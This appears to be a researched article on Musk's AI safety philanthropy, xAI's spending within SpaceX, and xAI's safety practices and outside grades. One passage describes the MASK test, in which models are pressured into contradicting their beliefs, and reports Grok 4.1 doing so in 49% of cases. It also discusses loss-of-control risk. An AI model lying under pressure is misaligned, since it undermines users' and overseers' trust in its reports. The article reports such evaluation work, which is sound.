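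From 2023 to 2025, the Musk Foundation gave roughly three-quarters of its money to The Foundation, another non-profit that Musk set up to run a science-focused school in Bastrop, Texas, and perhaps eventually a university. The Foundation received $137 million in 2023, $370 million in 2024 and more than $310 million in 2025. In October 2026 Musk also promised SpaceX shares to American children.

### Gifts to AI safety groups after 2015

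The foundation's website, as quoted in Inside Philanthropy's *Musk Foundation*, lists "development of safe artificial intelligence to benefit humanity" as one of five interests. Very little of the foundation's money has visibly gone to this work.

The exception is the $4 million that the Musk Foundation gave FLI in 2021. Intellispect, which publishes data from tax returns, lists this as the sixth-largest of the foundation's 42 grants that year, about 2.5% of the total. The largest were $55 million for a children's hospital and $54 million for a carbon-removal prize. The stated purpose of the grant to FLI was "safeguarding life and developing optimistic visions of the future", which doesn't mention AI. FLI also works on other dangers, such as biotechnology, so even this gift may not have been entirely for AI safety. Tegmark told VICE World News that Musk "plays no role in our grantmaking decisions".

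Around this time, the foundation was in contact with people who cared about AI risk. Alexander (2022), in *Elon Musk gave $5.7 billion to charity last year*, reports that several recipients dealt mainly with Igor Kurganov, a professional poker player active in effective altruism, a movement that treats AI risk as a top priority. But she found few obvious signs that the movement had influenced Musk's giving.

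The Musk Foundation's returns for 2023 and 2024 list every grant, and none went to an AI safety group. The closest grant in the 2024 *Return of Private Foundation* is $1.5 million to MIT for "research programs", a description too broad to identify the research. The sources for 2022 and 2025 are less complete. Inside Philanthropy's *Elon Musk Sent Most of His Charitable Dollars in 2022* reports that four recipients received 92% of that year's money, and that the rest included disaster relief and the rehabilitation of sea turtles. Tronco names the recipients of about $345 million of the 2025 total, none of them an AI safety group, but not the recipients of the remaining $50 million or so.

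Less information is available for 2019 and 2020. Intellispect's totals imply five grants in 2020, worth a combined $10.15 million, but Intellispect doesn't identify them. An older legal entity, also called the Musk Foundation, made its last four grants around then. GrantExec's *Musk Foundation* shows that three were for hurricane relief and the fourth put $1.4 million into a donor-advised fund.

| Year | Total given | To AI safety groups | To donor-advised funds | Source |
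|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–2018 | $65 million | None among the three largest recipients | $50 million | Coren |
| 2021 | $160 million | $4 million, to FLI | No figure | Intellispect |
| 2022 | $160 million | None known | No figure | Inside Philanthropy |
| 2023 | $237 million | None | $25 million | Musk Foundation |
| 2024 | $474 million | None | $35 million | Musk Foundation |
| 2025 | Nearly $400 million | None known | $20 million | Tronco |

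From 2021 to 2025 the foundation gave away about $1.4 billion, and FLI's $4 million was about 0.3% of that.

The donor-advised funds are the main reason for caution. The foundation put $80 million into them between 2023 and 2025, twenty times what it gave FLI in 2021. Musk has advisory control over the Fidelity fund that received the 2025 money. He could have sent some of it to AI safety groups without his name appearing, but he could also have sent it to hospitals or left it in the fund, since the law sets no deadline for paying it out. There is no evidence that any of it went to AI safety.

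FLI's own disclosures suggest that Musk gave it little or nothing in 2024 and 2025. It reported only $85,000 from individual and new donors in 2024. FLI's entry in the German parliament's lobbying register, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), shows that it received about €38.5 million in 2025, all but €20,000 to €40,000 of it from the Lightcone Foundation. FLI's ban on money from AI companies wouldn't necessarily stop Musk from giving as an individual. But FLI no longer depends on him. It describes the computer programmer Vitalik Buterin, who made a major gift in 2021, as its largest donor "by far".

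Inside Philanthropy says the $10 million pledged to FLI in 2015 came from the Musk Foundation, but the foundation's early records make that doubtful. Coren's yearly average implies that the foundation gave away only about $7 million from 2002 to 2015, and FLI isn't among the three recipients that received by far the most in the years just after. Musk probably paid FLI personally or through a donor-advised fund, in which case the foundation's tax returns wouldn't show how much of the $10 million he paid.

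## Spending on xAI and its safety work

Musk founded xAI in March 2023, the same month he signed an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause their most advanced work. The company is now part of SpaceX, whose AI business spent about $53 billion on data centres, chips and other lasting assets between January 2025 and September 2026. SpaceX gives no figure for safety spending in its accounts of that business, and outside graders have given xAI poor marks on safety.

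### The pause letter and the founding of xAI

Musk registered xAI in Nevada on 9 March 2023. On 22 March, FLI published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter called on laboratories to use the time to agree on safety rules that outside experts could check, and on governments to force a pause if the laboratories wouldn't stop. Musk and Stuart Russell signed it, but no leading laboratory paused.

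Musk announced xAI to the public in July, before the six months were over, and the company released its first model, Grok-1, in November.

The letter left laboratories free to train models up to the level of GPT-4, and Grok-1 was weaker than that, so Musk did nothing in 2023 that the letter asked laboratories not to do. He was, however, preparing to join the race that the letter was meant to slow down, and a pause would certainly have helped a newcomer. The timing therefore makes it easy to accuse him of trying to hold back his rivals while he caught up.

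### Musk's argument for building AI himself

In a television interview with Tucker Carlson in April 2023, Musk said he wanted an AI that sought the truth and tried to understand the universe. He thought such an AI would be unlikely to wipe out humanity, because people are an interesting part of the universe. He compared this with the way humans treat chimpanzees, saying that we could hunt them all down but are glad they exist and try to protect their habitats.

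The idea still appears in SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its sale of shares to the public, which defines truth seeking as the "active, relentless pursuit of what is objectively true about reality".

Truth seeking could make AI safer because people can supervise a machine more easily if it tells them honestly what it is doing and why. Musk's claim that curiosity would protect people is much weaker. A very capable machine whose only goal was to understand the universe might turn the Earth into telescopes and computers, just as the machine in the 2014 thought experiment turns it into paperclips. Chimpanzees aren't a reassuring example either, since they are endangered largely because of people. Even if curiosity did protect people, engineers would still need a reliable way to give a machine that goal and no other.

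Musk's other argument was that somebody would build very powerful AI anyway. When he launched xAI in July 2023, he said that he would pause the development of superintelligence if he could, but that a pause didn't seem realistic, so he would try to build it well. He had reasoned similarly about OpenAI, which he helped found as a counterweight to Google.

An obvious objection to xAI, which also applied to OpenAI, is that another strong competitor speeds up the race, a danger Musk had acknowledged that March. SpaceX now tells investors which kinds of company are best placed to "win the AI race", and boasts that Grok has had "one of the fastest iteration cycles in the industry". Joining a race can still be the safer choice if the newcomer is more careful than the companies it overtakes, or makes them more careful. Musk's case therefore depends a good deal on how xAI handles safety.

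### What the AI business has spent

xAI bought X, the social network formerly called Twitter, in March 2025, and SpaceX bought xAI on 2 February 2026. SpaceX then sold shares to the public in June, in what SiliconANGLE's *SpaceX stock falls 8% as first earnings beat is overshadowed* (2026) called the largest such offering on record. As a result, it has to publish accounts that xAI, as a private company, could keep to itself.

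The prospectus covers the period up to March 2026. The figures below for the next two quarters come from press reports of SpaceX's results: Fortune's *SpaceX revenue surges 92% to $7.8 billion, blowing past Wall Street expectations* (2026), The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030*, EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026), and Gerut's *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (2026). Capital expenditure is money spent on lasting assets, here mostly data centres and chips.

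| Period | AI revenue | AI operating loss | AI capital expenditure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $3.2 billion | $6.4 billion | $12.7 billion | SpaceX |
| January–March 2026 | $0.8 billion | $2.5 billion | $7.7 billion | SpaceX |
| April–June 2026 | $2.6 billion | $1.3 billion | $15.8 billion | Gerut; The Next Web; Fortune |
| July–September 2026 | $7.6 billion | No figure | $16.4 billion | EconoTimes |

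Capital expenditure in the first nine months of 2026 came to about $40 billion, more than three times the total for 2025. Much of the money has gone into two groups of data centres around Memphis, Tennessee, called Colossus and Colossus II, which together provide about one gigawatt of computing power. SpaceX got the first part of Colossus running inside an old factory in 122 days, and the first part of Colossus II running in 91. It also built its own gas power plant. Opponents have sued or threatened to sue, saying that SpaceX ran gas turbines without the required permits. SpaceX says it has since obtained the permits.

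Adding the losses to the capital expenditure would count much of the same money twice. If a company buys $10 billion of chips and expects them to last five years, it records $10 billion of capital expenditure immediately and then $2 billion of depreciation, an operating cost, in each of the five years. Depreciation and similar charges in the AI business came to $3.6 billion in 2025, more than half the size of that year's operating loss. Another $1.1 billion of the business's costs was pay in shares.

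The losses also include X's. SpaceX has rewritten its past accounts as if it had always owned both xAI and X, so its AI business appears to have lost $4 billion in 2023, when xAI was just starting. Nearly all of that was a $3.8 billion write-down of the Twitter brand after Musk dropped the name. The loss fell to $1.6 billion in 2024. Even the 2025 loss includes $487 million of restructuring charges, mainly for settlements with former Twitter employees.

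Research and development spending is a better guide to the cost of Grok itself. SpaceX reports that this spending by the AI business was $186 million in 2023, $1.2 billion in 2024 and $5.1 billion in 2025. Most of the increase in 2025 came from computing. Depreciation on chips added $1.7 billion, cloud computing and other infrastructure $1.4 billion, and staff and overheads about $0.8 billion.

The table probably leaves out some spending. xAI rents computing equipment under three leases from Valor Equity Partners, an investment firm whose founder, Antonio Gracias, sits on SpaceX's board. The lease payments will total about $20 billion, and companies don't usually count rent as capital expenditure.

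### Profits and customers

SpaceX made its first operating profit as a public company in the third quarter of 2026, which Gerut reports was $2.79 billion. The satellite internet business earned $2.37 billion of this, leaving about $420 million for rockets and AI combined. These totals don't show whether the AI business made a profit, but it did if the rocket business lost money, as it had at the start of the year.

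Much of the improvement came from renting out computers. In a prospectus passage quoted in cachecow's forum thread *SpaceX S-1*, SpaceX disclosed that Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for capacity at Colossus and Colossus II, with a reduced fee in the first two months. If the full fee began in July as planned, Anthropic paid $3.75 billion in the third quarter, about half of the AI business's revenue. Gerut lists Google as another customer.

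Part of the sum now pays for computers that run a rival's AI, so it is harder to call all of it spending on xAI's own models.

Renting computers to Google and Anthropic also weakens the argument that Musk must build AI to avoid leaving the field to others. He co-founded OpenAI to compete with Google and later started xAI to compete with OpenAI. Supplying the companies that xAI is meant to counterbalance is an odd strategy, even if, as a defender could argue, they would have found the capacity elsewhere and the rent helps pay for Grok.

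### Whose money it is

Musk controls this spending, but SpaceX's other owners have helped pay for it. Before the share sale he held 85.1% of the votes in SpaceX and roughly half of the shares, counting some that he would receive only if the company met certain targets. The other owners include the venture capital firms Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia Capital, the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing*.

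Lenders have supplied a large part of the rest. SpaceX owed $29.1 billion at the end of March 2026, having taken out a $20 billion loan that month, partly to pay off debts that came with xAI and X. Its satellite internet business, which made an operating profit of $4.4 billion in 2025, also contributes, since SpaceX can move money between its businesses.

Investors and lenders expect to get their money back with a profit, while Musk's gifts to FLI and OpenAI were donations. The AI figures therefore show what a company under his control chose to build, but not how much of his own fortune he gave up for it.

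### Safety work inside the company

SpaceX divides the AI business's costs into the cost of providing its services, research and development, sales and administration, and restructuring. Safety work could fall under any of the first three, but SpaceX doesn't list it separately. SpaceX also reports having more than 22,000 full-time employees but doesn't say how many work on AI safety. AI companies rarely publish such numbers, so their absence is only weak evidence that xAI spends little on safety.

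SpaceX says in the prospectus that it devotes "significant resources" to developing, testing and maintaining its AI, and that dealing with the risks may require "substantial investment". The measures it describes are mostly filters, human reviewers, age controls and labels on AI-made content. These matter for people who use Grok and X, but they have less to do with the danger Musk described in 2014 of an AI that its makers can't control.

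xAI addressed that danger in its risk management framework, a document setting out which risks it tests for and what results it will accept. It published a draft in February 2025 and a full version that August. The framework covers malicious use, such as help with making weapons, and loss of control.

To assess the risk of loss of control, xAI relied heavily on an honesty test called MASK. The testers first ask a model a neutral question to find out what it believes. They then pressure it to say something else, for example by telling it to act as a company's publicist, and count how often it contradicts its belief. Under the August framework, xAI could release a model that was dishonest in less than half of the cases.

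That is a low bar, especially for a company that says its purpose is truth. In November 2025 xAI reported a rate of 49% for Grok 4.1 in its reasoning mode, which barely passed. MASK also measures control only indirectly. A model that flatters or misleads when told to would not necessarily resist being switched off, and an honest model might still be dangerous.

The 49% appeared in a model card, a developer's report on a model and its test results. xAI hasn't always published these on time. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 without one, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticized the omission. xAI added the card in August.

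Several senior people left xAI in early 2026, including co-founders Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba. Only six of the twelve founders remained. Former employees told The Verge that safety was a "dead org" at the company. Musk replied that safety was everyone's job.

Both sides had reasons to exaggerate. The former employees were speaking anonymously about a company they had left, and Musk was defending it just after selling it to SpaceX. His reply has some merit, because a separate safety team can achieve very little if the engineers who build the models ignore it. But a company that makes everyone responsible for safety can still need a few people with the time to look for problems and the authority to stop a release when they find one.

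### Outside grades

FLI, which Musk's pledge helped establish as a funder of AI safety research, now regularly publishes safety grades for xAI. For its AI Safety Index, FLI gathers evidence on each company from public documents and a questionnaire. A panel of outside experts then grades the company in areas such as risk assessment, governance and whether it has a credible plan for controlling very powerful AI. The overall score works like an American grade point average, where 4 is roughly an A and a score near 0 is an F.

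In December 2025 the panel gave xAI a D, with a score of 1.17. xAI ranked fourth of eight companies, none of which got above a C+.

FLI campaigns for stricter control of AI, so it isn't a neutral publisher, though the outside panel decides the grades. A bigger limitation is that the panel can judge only what it can see. A company that does good safety work in private will score badly, while one that publishes excellent plans may score well without following them. The index is therefore better evidence of xAI's openness and stated policies than of how Grok behaves.
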